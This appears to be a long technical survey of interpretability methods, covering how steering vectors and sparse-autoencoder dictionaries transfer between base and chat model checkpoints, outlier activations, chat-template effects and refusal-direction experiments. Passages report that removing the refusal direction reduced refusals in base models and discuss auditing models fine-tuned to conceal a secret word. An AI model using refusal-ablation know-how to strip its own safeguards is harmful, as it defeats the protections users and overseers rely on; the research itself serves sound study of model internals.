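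Suppose that post-training turned a model's ordinary activations slightly away from a trait, so that their cosine with the trait vector, k, is 0.1 in the base model and −0.1 in the post-trained one. A push of half the activation's norm brings the base model to a cosine of 0.52 and the post-trained model to 0.37. The weaker result reflects a real change from training. If the researcher instead sets the target cosine γ to 0.45 in both models, the base model receives a push of about 0.4 times its norm and the post-trained model about 0.6, which hides the change. A careful study could report both comparisons, because equal pushes show whether training made the model harder to move towards the trait, and equal angles show whether the later layers still respond in the same way once the activation gets there.

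The norm remains a separate setting. Aparin and Gaintseva got more fluent text by increasing it by 20 per cent. At γ = 0.7, which is very strong steering, the increase cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. If one checkpoint produces garbled text under strong steering and another does not, how the method handles the norm could be part of the reason.

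No one has compared these methods on checkpoints from a single training run. Average-norm scaling is probably adequate when only the source changes, as in the OLMo-3 Instruct results. Scaling by token is safer when the targets include base models. None of the three methods corrects for a low cosine between the transferred vector and the target's own vector, so a transfer study should report that cosine along with the coefficient.

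## Sparse autoencoders and tokens with very large activations

The formula used for OLMo-3 scales a steering vector by the target model's average activation norm. A few tokens with very large norms can dominate that average and distort the vector's direction. When researchers moved thousands of directions at once between base models and their chat versions, they saw how much damage these tokens do.

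### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, write it as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction, f holds the weight on each direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most of the weights to zero. In Gemma Scope, it zeroes every weight below a learned threshold. Training penalises both the error in ĥ and the number of nonzero weights. The dictionary has far more directions than the activation has coordinates, and researchers hope that each direction stands for a recognisable concept.

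A dictionary works on another checkpoint only if both the coordinates and the scale of the activations carry over. The scale matters because the dictionary's thresholds are fixed. Suppose b_enc is zero and a direction has a threshold of 10 and a weight of 9. If fine-tuning multiplies the activation by 1.2, the weight becomes 10.8 and the direction switches on, even though the next block's input is the same as before after normalisation.

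### Dictionaries swapped between base and chat models

In July 2024, researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on its chat version. Both used activations from layer 16 on ordinary text without a chat template. The researchers then applied each autoencoder to the other model.

The two main measures were explained variance and loss recovered. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. Loss recovered is based on how much the model's error in predicting the next token (its loss) increases when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. A score of 100 per cent means no increase, and 0 per cent means the rebuilt activations did no better than replacing the activations with zeros.

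| Dictionary | Model | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.12 | 98.7% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 0.28 | 96.8% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% |

The base dictionary was almost as good on the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary, measured by loss. The chat dictionary did worse on the base model, where it increased the loss by more than twice as much as the base model's own dictionary did. The difference is hard to see in the percentages of loss recovered, because their baseline replaces every activation with zeros, which raises the loss to 10.37, and almost any reconstruction scores well against that. Reasoning vectors in Llama and Qwen similarly moved better from the base model to the instruct model than in the other direction.

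Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. On the Mistral chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary explained 49.7 per cent of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 54.4 per cent. Part of the weakness therefore came from the kind of text rather than from the change of model.

All these figures exclude outlier tokens, whose activations exceeded a norm threshold and which made up at most 0.22 per cent of the tokens in any model. When the researchers kept those tokens, the base dictionary's explained variance on the Mistral chat model fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent, and its mean squared error rose from 1,327 to 724,350. The chat dictionary's error on the same activations stayed at 1,054. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct outliers if it was trained on them, but the base dictionary had not learned the chat model's outliers. Judged by squared error alone,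 the transfer would have looked like a complete failure because of these few tokens.

Fine-tuning the base dictionary on 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed this. The dictionary then explained 65.4 per cent of the variance with the outliers included, and its error fell to 1,189. Training a dictionary from scratch took 800 million tokens.

Gemma v1 2B's dictionaries did not transfer even without the outliers. The researchers attributed this to the model's weights, which differed far more between the base and chat versions than in other fine-tuned models. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model and does not show how the larger weight change affected the activations.

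### Massive activations

The very large norms come from a few coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, the two largest coordinates had sizes of 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2. A token with both would have a norm of at least 3,000.

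In that model, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, so they are present at any middle layer where a researcher might steer. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them, while in Mistral-7B and Mixtral they also occur at punctuation and at common words such as "of".

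These coordinates carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Accuracy did not change when they set the four coordinates to their average values instead. The coordinates act as a built-in constant. Other tokens attend strongly to the tokens that contain them, which adds nearly the same vector to each token's attention output.

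Fine-tuning mostly leaves massive activations in place. Sun and colleagues found that they had similar sizes and positions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, but that they disappeared from the newline token in the fine-tuned Mixtral. A change in input format can also move them without any change in the weights. Adding a start-of-text token moved some of Mixtral's massive activations to that token, but did not move those in the Llama 2 models.

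In the dictionary experiments, newlines made up 26 per cent of the outliers in base Mistral-7B and 46 per cent in its chat version. Every outlier in base Qwen 1.5 0.5B was a start-of-text token, but 71 per cent of the outliers in its chat version were other tokens in the first ten positions. A list of outlier tokens compiled on a base model may therefore miss most of the outliers in its chat version.

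### Gemma Scope's chat-model test

Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on base models and left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. For comparison, they trained some on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used the same kind of documents, but put the template text that opens a user's turn before each one and the text that opens the model's reply after it. They trained on every token except those that open the user's turn.

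They gave two reasons for leaving out the prefix. Its activations have much larger norms than those of other tokens, and they are identical in every document, because the prefix tokens never change and a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Including the prefix would have given a few constant, very long vectors a large influence on the training error.

Lieberum and colleagues then had the chat model answer 1,024 prompts and rebuilt its activations with both sets of dictionaries. The base dictionaries increased the loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did, but they left a larger share of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. They also tried rescaling the chat activations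 to the base model's average norm, but this made the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity very slightly worse, so a difference in overall scale doesn't explain why the base dictionaries did worse in this pair of models.

A sparse autoencoder can increase the loss only slightly and still reconstruct the direction a researcher cares about poorly. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter model on chat conversations. The model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.98 with the original when rebuilt with the adapted dictionaries, and 0.86 (an angle of about 31 degrees) with the base ones. On the chat model's own answers, the base dictionary for layer 15 increased the loss by 0.146 and the adapted one by 0.022. The increases differ more than sixfold, but the loss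 recovered was 98 per cent for the base dictionary and 100 per cent for the adapted one.

### How outlier tokens distort steering

The same tokens can also disrupt a steering experiment that doesn't use a dictionary. If 99 tokens in a text have a norm of 50 and one has a norm of 3,000, the mean norm is 79.5, although no token has a norm near that value. In a text of ten tokens with one such outlier, the mean is 345.

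A researcher who multiplies the mean norm by a steering coefficient of 0.5 intends to add a vector of length 25. With the mean from the long text, the vector has length 39.75, and adding it turns an ordinary token's activation at right angles to it by 38 degrees instead of 27. With the mean from the short text, the vector has length 172.5 and turns the activation by 74 degrees. The same coefficient therefore produces different steering strengths depending on the length of the texts used to measure the norm. A root mean square is even more sensitive to very large activations because it squares the norms before averaging, and for the long text it is 304.

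Scaling a steering vector by the mean activation norm can create a false difference between checkpoints. Suppose the base model has outliers at the first token and at one newline, and fine-tuning removes the newline outlier, as in Mixtral. With 100 tokens, the mean norm falls from 109 to 79.5, while ordinary tokens keep a norm of 50. With a coefficient of 0.5, the added vector's norm is 1.09 times that of an ordinary token in the base model and 0.80 times in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model would seem harder to steer only because the added vector was smaller.

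Outliers can also enter the steering vector. A massive activation is nearly constant, so it cancels in a difference of means if it has the same weight in both averages, but not if the two sets of texts differ in length. Suppose rude answers have 50 tokens, polite answers have 100, and each contains one outlier of norm 3,000 pointing in the same direction. The outlier contributes 60 to the average for rude answers and 30 to the average for polite ones, leaving a component of length 30 in the difference. If the real difference in rudeness has length 10 and is perpendicular to the outlier, the steering vector has a cosine of only 0.32 with the rudeness direction.

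Rescaling this vector to length 1 does not remove the contamination, which can also make a direction appear to have persisted through training when it did not. The outlier coordinates tend to stay the same, so vectors from two checkpoints would both contain the component of length 30, and their cosine would be 0.9 even if the two rudeness directions were unrelated.

### Removing outliers from the estimate

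The table compares four ways to estimate the norm of an ordinary token on the same invented texts of 100 tokens. The correct answer is 50 in both columns.

| Estimate | Outlier at the first token | Outliers at the first token and one newline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 79.5 | 109 |
| Mean without the first token | 50 | 79.8 |
| Median | 50 | 50 |
| Mean without tokens above ten times the median | 50 | 50 |

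Dropping the first token is simple and is enough for a model such as Llama 2 13B, but in Llama 2 7B it leaves the outliers at newlines and full stops. Using the median norm doesn't require knowing where the outliers are, and it works as long as they are a small minority. Neither method is a complete solution for a difference of means. Scaling a vector by the median norm, for example, doesn't remove outliers from the averages used to extract it. A norm cutoff can remove their effect on both the scale and the vector if the researcher applies it at both steps.

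Masking template tokens removes activations that are constant across prompts or that exist only in the chat model's input. It misses newlines inside the user's text, and masking the whole template can remove the signal being studied. For example, Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal directions from the template tokens after the instruction. Gemma Scope's narrower masking rule would have kept the tokens that open the model's reply.

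When two checkpoints are run on the same text, it is safest to find the outliers in each and exclude the combined list from both. Otherwise, a token that is an outlier only in the base model will be left out of that model's average but included in the other's. The same list is useful for choosing which tokens to skip when steering with a vector scaled to each token's norm. With a coefficient of 0.5, a token of norm 3,000 would receive a vector of length 1,500, which would disturb the constant that the model uses in processing the rest of the text.

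### Reading fine-tuned models with older tools

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous round's model. Control models received the same amount of training on human-written text. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models fitted the models trained on synthetic text worse than the controls, and the gap widened over the rounds. In Gemma, the gap was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19, so testing only an early layer would have missed most of the change.

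Fine-tuning the dictionaries closed most of the gap in reconstruction but did not always restore the individual directions. In Pythia, classifiers that used only the one to five most informative directions remained worse than in the control, while classifiers that used the whole dictionary recovered. The dictionary still contained the information, but it was spread over more directions. Gupte and colleagues use a simplified autoencoder with no sparsity penalty to explain how this can happen. Rotating its directions within the space they span leaves every reconstruction unchanged but mixes the information that each direction carries. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind. Each condition had only one training run.

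This weakens the case for the repair of the Mistral dictionary, because the evaluation measured reconstruction and sparsity but not whether each direction kept its meaning. It also complicates studies that use an unchanged dictionary to measure the effects of fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B to versions fine-tuned on four tasks, and assumes that any change in a dictionary's output reflects a real shift in the model's representations. But an activation can grow long enough to cross a threshold without changing direction, and a few outliers can dominate an average, so the size of the change in output is a poor measure of how much the model's concepts changed.

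Natural language autoencoders rescale every activation to the same norm, so a uniform change in length cannot affect the result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

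*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on four chat models, using 20 versions of each that were fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. On prompts about the secret, average explained variance rose by 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 0.02 and 0.05 for the two Gemma 3 models, and fell by 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B. The increase for Qwen does not necessarily mean that the tool worked better on the fine-tuned versions. The score divides the error by the original model's variance, so it could also rise if the activations became more uniform.

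The amount of fine-tuning mattered more clearly within the Qwen2.5 family. The tool for Qwen2.5-7B worked about as well as before on a version with light preference training, but was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. The method removes the activations' length, so a difference in norm cannot explain that failure. The size of the shift in the activations is not a full explanation either. Relative to the normal variation between prompts, Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured a shift of 0.52 in the larger Gemma model and 0.72 in Llama, yet Llama's loss of explained variance was about seven times as large as Gemma's.

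A tool trained on the fine-tuned model can perform worse than one transferred from the original model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model identified a fine-tuned model's hidden concept exactly in 94 per cent of cases. The figure was 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with other hidden concepts, and only 35 per cent for those trained on models with the same concept. This last group had been trained with the concept present throughout, and became selectively worse at reporting it. The performance of a tool trained on the target model is therefore not a safe upper limit for that of a transferred tool, and an auditor should test both on concepts already known to be present.

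## Refusal directions in base models and the chat template

Besides having unusually long activations, template tokens change what a model writes, and a base model may never have learned what they mean. Both problems make it harder to tell whether refusal exists before post-training. In September 2024, researchers tested this by taking refusal directions from three chat models and adding them to the corresponding base models. The directions made the base models refuse more, but a follow-up showed that changing the prompt could do the same.

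### What a chat template contains

A chat model receives a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. Its chat template is code that converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Qwen's template, for example, writes a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a newline, the user's message and a marker that closes the turn. It then opens another turn with the word "assistant" and a newline, so the natural continuation is the assistant's reply.

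The markers are usually special tokens. Each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary with its own embedding, so the model cannot infer its meaning from the letters a person would see. Some templates use plain words instead. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the formats of five chat models, including DeepSeek-7B-Chat, which marks turns with "User:" and "Assistant:". A base model is likely to have seen similar labels in ordinary transcripts.

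### Tokens that pretraining barely changes

A token's input embedding receives gradients only from text that contains the token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that the embeddings of tokens that never appear shrink towards zero if training applies weight decay to them, and otherwise stay at their initial values, which are usually small. The paper also explains that in models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, every training step pushes the embeddings of all unseen tokens away from the average output, so they end up pointing in similar directions.

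Land and Bartolo used these signs to find under-trained tokens without access to the training data. They ranked each model's vocabulary, took the most suspicious 2 per cent, and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. This test confirmed 20 of 639 candidates in Llama 2 7B, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. For OLMo v1.7, they could check the training data, and the method's results closely tracked how often each token had appeared there.

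Most of Land and Bartolo's examples of undertrained tokens are fragments of words, usernames or code. Many models also contain untrained special tokens, which developers reserve so that they can fine-tune a model later without changing its tokeniser. Jamba v0.1 had 1,542 of them, and the only special token used in pretraining was the one that marks the start of a text. However, Land and Bartolo also found signs that the mask token had appeared in some models' training data, probably because code and guides about language models contain it as ordinary text. Chat markers could have entered pretraining in the same way.

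The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes chat markers that were definitely untrained. The developers gave the markers for the assistant's turn random embeddings before pretraining and left them unchanged until mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The smaller model, XS.2, still trained successfully, but in M.1 the mismatch between the markers and ordinary tokens destabilised training. The developers fixed this by setting each marker's embedding to the average of the embeddings for the pieces of its name, then training only the embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps. Using a chat template with a checkpoint from the end of M.1's pretraining would therefore have fed the model random embeddings for these markers.

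### Vectors taken at a template token

An untrained marker can have a substantial effect even if its embedding is tiny. Suppose an ordinary token's embedding has length 1 and the marker's has length 0.01. RMSNorm rescales both to almost the same length before the first block, so the block receives the marker's arbitrary direction at nearly full strength. If the block then adds an output of length 0.5, that output makes up nearly all of the marker's activation, whereas an ordinary token's activation still consists mostly of its own embedding. From the first layer on, the marker's activation is the model's response to an input that did not occur in its training. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding such tokens, lists abnormal internal activations and repetitive or nonsensical output among their known effects.

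A difference of means removes part of this problem, because the marker is the same in harmful and harmless prompts and its own embedding cancels. What remains is the information that attention carried to the marker from the request. In a chat model, post-training can shape these positions to hold the information that the reply depends on. In a base model, an untrained marker has no learned pattern of attention, so its activations may contain little about the request, or may contain the topic but nothing related to refusing. A vector extracted there could be weak even if the base model represents refusal well at other tokens.

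The risk depends on which template token the researcher uses. In the four Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues tested, the best position was the final newline, an ordinary token with a well-trained embedding. In both Llama 3 models, it was the fifth token from the end, the marker that closes the user's turn. The result of repeating the Llama 3 extraction on the base model would therefore depend on how well pretraining had trained that marker. The newline is safer, but attention can still carry information to it from the untrained markers before it.

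Published work doesn't always make clear whether a base model can use its chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in the chat template. The study therefore gave the base model plain questions and the chat model templated ones. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34 per cent of the chat model's answers to introspective prompts and in less than 9 per cent of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

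Yet *DUET* (2026) used the same base model's chat template for every training and test prompt. Its method applies reinforcement learning to the model's own answers, which would be difficult if those answers started as pure gibberish. The disagreement may come from different sampling settings or from differences in how the software handled the template's markers, since a tokeniser can read a typed marker as one special token or split it into ordinary characters. A researcher can check both by inspecting the token IDs and reading some unsteered output before extracting a vector.

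Another check is to compare the assistant marker's embedding with the embeddings of untrained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) followed Land and Bartolo by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, which showed what an untrained embedding looked like in that model. In a finished checkpoint, unused reserved tokens can serve the same purpose. If the assistant marker's embedding closely resembles theirs, the model has probably not learned the marker.

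### Moving refusal directions into base models

The September 2024 experiment used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to extract a refusal vector from each base model and each chat model. It added the vector at every token, at the layer the vector came from, with a tuned coefficient. It then tested the models on 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

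They could not use each chat template unchanged in every base model, so they chose the prompts separately.

| Base model | Chat version | Prompt given to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | The chat template, unchanged |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B IT | The chat template with "assistant" in place of "model" and a colon after each role |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.1 | The plain words "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:", without Vicuna's system prompt |

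The base version of Qwen handled its chat template well, which surprised the researchers. The base version of Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own template. An altered prompt containing "Assistant:" worked even though it kept Gemma's special tokens, so the fact that those tokens were untrained cannot have been the whole problem. "Assistant:" is probably a more familiar sign of dialogue in ordinary text than "model", and that may have been enough for the base model to continue the text as dialogue.

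Vicuna's system prompt describes a conversation between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The researchers removed the prompt because a base model could have picked up the assistant's behaviour from the description alone.

Without steering, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for the chat models. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. Refusal therefore didn't begin with chat training. The size of the gap is uncertain because the base models of Gemma and LLaMA 1 were given a different prompt from the one their chat versions usually get, and part of the gap may come from the wording.

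Steering raised refusals of harmful requests in the base models to over 88 per cent. Vectors from the base model and from the chat model both worked, and they usually produced slightly different answers. They also made the base models refuse harmless requests. This test is more informative because the models refused harmless requests so rarely without steering that baseline refusals could not explain a large increase. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1.

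For Qwen and Gemma, this is good evidence that the base model already responds to a refusal direction similar to the chat model's. It doesn't show that the base-derived and chat-derived vectors are equally strong, because tuning the coefficient can hide a difference in strength, and refusal rates near 90 per cent leave little room for a difference to appear. The published comparison also used unsteered output as its baseline, not random or shuffled vectors of equal length. Because refusals were counted by their opening phrases, a vector that merely makes "sorry" more likely could score well, though some of the published answers went on to give reasons for refusing.

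LLaMA 1 was less consistent. It refused about half of the harmful requests without steering, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Vectors from both models induced more refusals, but the base model's vector often produced what the researchers called incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Scoring by opening phrases doesn't distinguish these from refusals on principle. The transfer into LLaMA 1 did change its behaviour, but the two vectors may have triggered different behaviours.

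### How much the prompt alone can do

In a follow-up, the researchers tested Pythia-12B, a base model trained on a public dataset. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in the plain format with "User:" and "Assistant:". When they put Vicuna's system prompt first, it refused all of them, although many of those refusals were again incompetent.

Two sentences of description therefore raised the refusal rate by 87 points without steering. In the main experiment, steering raised refusals from an average of 48 per cent to over 88 per cent, or about 40 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that describing the assistant can change behaviour more than a successful steering vector does. It also indicates roughly how large a false transfer from a mismatched baseline could be.

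All the Pythia prompts used ordinary words, so special tokens did not cause this effect. A template's markers may therefore change a result because they are meaningless to a base model, and its words may independently change it by leading the model to imitate a particular sort of speaker. Better-trained markers would solve only the problem of meaningless markers.

The system prompt could also hide a successful transfer. If the model already refuses every harmful request with that prompt, a refusal vector cannot raise the refusal rate. A researcher who tested steering only on those requests would record no effect and might wrongly conclude that the base model lacks the direction.

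### Have base models already seen chats?

A common objection to the September 2024 experiment is that modern base models are not purely models of web text. Qwen's developers say they include instruction data in pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write and filter some of the training text for Qwen2. They described including instruction data as a continuation of earlier practice, so they probably did the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe output. Such filtering could remove examples of people complying with harmful requests and leave refusals as the more likely continuation.

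If the objection is right, a successful transfer still shows that the base and chat checkpoints share a refusal direction, but it is weaker evidence about where that direction came from. Both checkpoints may have learned it from the same kind of conversation, if the developers added some of that data before what they call the end of pretraining. Exposure to chats during pretraining would also explain why Qwen's base model had no trouble with its template.

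LLaMA 1 and Pythia both refuse some harmful requests, even though LLaMA 1's web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Pythia's dataset is older still. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because statements such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common online. That would fit the incompetent refusals, since people who write this usually mean that they don't know the answer.

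But these two models show only that refusal can arise without chatbot transcripts. Base and chat directions matched most closely in Qwen and Gemma, where the objection is strongest, and least closely in LLaMA 1. Chat data in pretraining could explain that pattern, but so could LLaMA 1's lower general ability, which the researchers also noticed in its answers. Separating the two explanations would require base models of similar ability trained with and without conversations.

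### Reading the refusal direction without steering

Arditi and colleagues had used a different method to look for the refusal direction in base models. In an appendix to their study of chat models, they measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction, without changing the activations. In both the base and chat models of all four pairs they examined, the similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones.

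They added a newline to the end of every instruction and read the activation there in both models, so neither measurement came from the template tokens that follow a request. The prompts still differed, because only the chat model received the template text that comes before the instruction. That text could shift all of the chat model's activations by a similar amount, but it cannot easily explain the gap between harmful and harmless instructions in the base model, which had no template. A cosine ignores the activation's norm, so a difference in norms between the checkpoints would not affect it.

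Like a probe, this measurement cannot show that the model uses the information. A base model could separate descriptions of crimes from recipes without any tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, and that a base model given a question is likely to produce another question. The 48 per cent refusal rate is compatible with this because it comes from prompts with labelled turns, which give a base model a reason to answer as an assistant that a question on its own does not.

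The appendix suggests that base models contain the information, and the September 2024 experiment suggests that they can use it to refuse when the prompt looks like a conversation. A later section covers the reverse test, which adds a refusal vector from a base model to its instruct versions and has its own problems.

### Instruction vectors that beat the native ones

Researchers have also moved behaviours other than refusal from chat models to base models. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for instructions such as "answer in JSON" or "use only lowercase letters". Each vector was the difference between mean activations at the last input token for requests with and without the instruction, scaled to length 1. They then added vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2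 2B and 9B to the activations of the base versions.

They set the strength separately for each activation:

c = z − u·h

where u is the unit vector, u·h is the activation's current component along it, and z is the average component on inputs that contain the instruction. If z is 10 and the current component is 4, they add 6. This prevents over-steering an activation that already points the right way, but z depends on the scale of the model's activations, so in a transfer the researcher should measure it in the target.

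The transferred vectors improved both base models' compliance with the format instructions, whether or not the prompt also stated the instruction. In Gemma 2 2B, they worked better than the base model's own vectors in both settings. A program checked compliance, which makes a false positive less likely than when counting apologetic phrases. A model that repeats one word will still satisfy an instruction to avoid commas, but Stolfo and colleagues also checked fluency when they chose the layer.

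A transferred vector can therefore outperform the native vector. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may represent instructions better. Base models also fail to comply more often, and Stolfo and colleagues note that vectors extracted from inputs where the model fails to comply may be less effective.

Prompt format may also contribute. With a chat template, both versions of a request end on the same template token. In plain text, one version ends with the request and the other with the instruction, so subtracting their activations can also capture the difference between their last words. If the base model's vectors came from plain text, they could have been worse for that reason alone. Comparing a transferred vector with native vectors extracted in more than one format would help separate these explanations.

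### Changing only the format

All these experiments change the model, and often the prompt as well. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, kept the weights and the steering vector fixed and changed only the prompt format. The paper compares an ordinary chat prompt with an agent prompt, which wraps the same request in instructions to reason step by step and use tools. Any difference in the effect of steering must come from the prompt, so the experiment shows how large a format effect can be without any training.

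Pinto steered at a range of coefficients in each format, using up to 200 requests per model, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rate of coherent refusals. The midpoint of that curve is the coefficient that produces half the full effect. The table gives the midpoints for inducing refusal.

| Model | Chat format | Agent format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
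| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1%, not significant |

The vector still worked in every case, but the format changed the strength it needed. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed over a third less in the agent format, while Llama needed about a fifth more. The increase for Llama is less certain, because its confidence interval included zero when Pinto applied a stricter rule for selecting coefficients.

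A test at one coefficient would have missed this. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of the agent-format effect to the chat-format effect ranged from 10 to 0.84, depending on the coefficient. It was 1.04 at a coefficient of 53, and the ratio for Llama was 1.00 at a coefficient of 9. Judging by either result, the format would seem to make no difference, though the two midpoints had moved in opposite directions. The formats look alike once steering is strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything.

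Differences in activation norms don't explain the shifts. In the five cases Pinto analysed, norms were 9 to 14 per cent lower in the agent format than in the chat format, so the coefficient needed for the same relative strength would be lower by the same percentage. On that basis, the midpoint for Qwen2.5-7B should have been between 28 and 30, but it was 20.6. The midpoint for Llama should have fallen, but it rose. Dividing by the norm is still sensible, but it cannot correct for everything a prompt changes.

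The vectors came from chat prompts, so they might suit chat better. Pinto checked this in one model by extracting a vector in the agent format. With that vector, the shift between formats in inducing refusal became larger, so using chat prompts to extract the original vector did not cause the shift in that model.

Besides the agent instructions, the only difference between the two prompts was a sentence in the chat version encouraging the model to comply. Removing such a sentence should make refusal easier to induce, which could account for part of the decrease in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. An earlier measurement on one model family found no clear effect from this change, but it used a single coefficient. Whether the shift came from the agent instructions, the missing sentence, or both, the wording of the prompt caused it.

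Pinto also excluded a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, whose fitted midpoint appeared to rise from 16.7 in the chat format to 37.1 in the agent format. In the agent format, the effect on coherent refusals fell from almost complete at a coefficient of 30 to zero at 43, because the output had become incoherent. The fit placed the midpoint on this decline, but the observed curve first crossed the halfway level at a lower coefficient in the agent format than in chat. A study comparing two checkpoints could make the same error and report that training had made a model resistant to steering.

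These models had all been through post-training and could process both formats. A base model given template markers it wasn't trained on could show larger shifts. If a study changes both the checkpoint and the format, a one-third difference in the required coefficient is therefore weak evidence that training changed anything.

### Four ways to choose the prompts

A transfer study between a base model and its post-trained version has to choose a format for each.

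| Design | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat template for both | Identical tokens and positions | The base model may not have learned the markers |
| Plain text for both | Identical tokens, all familiar to the base model | The post-trained model may behave abnormally |
| Each model's usual format | Both models behave as their developers intended | The format changes along with the checkpoint |
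| Crossed formats | Separates the effect of training from that of the format | More tests, and one combination may be unusable |

It is simplest to use the same template for the base and chat models when the base model can use it, as with Qwen 1.5. The base model must at least write fluent answers in the template, and comparing the embeddings of the template's markers with those of unused tokens would give stronger evidence that it can use the template.

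Plain text prompts avoid giving the base model an unfamiliar template, but they can disrupt the chat model. Arditi and colleagues found that some chat models behave poorly without their templates. Gemma 7B IT had a loss of 5.98 on ordinary text without a template, and 2.34 on answers to instructions with one. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 8B Instruct were 2.35 and 1.91. The texts differ, so the missing template doesn't explain the whole gap, but a vector that fails in Gemma on plain text may have failed because the model was already behaving abnormally. Labelling the turns in ordinary words is a reasonable compromise if the chat model also handles that format well.

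Researchers can test each model in its usual format to answer a practical question, such as whether a vector found before post-training will work in the product people use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for OLMo-3, so the difference in format could distort their comparisons between the base and released models, but not those between vectors added to the released model.

Crossing the formats means testing each model in both formats. The invented figures below show how many percentage points the same vector adds to the refusal rate at the same relative strength.

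| Target | Plain dialogue | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +20 | +50 |
| Post-trained model | +45 | +60 |

A study that tested each model in its usual format, plain dialogue for the base model and the template for the post-trained one, would compare 20 with 60 and attribute the 40-point difference to post-training. In the full table, post-training adds 25 points in plain dialogue and only 10 in the template. The template adds 30 points in the base model and 15 in the post-trained one. Each cell needs its own unsteered baseline, and a sweep of coefficients in each would show whether a small effect reflects a weak vector or a shift in the curve of effect against coefficient.

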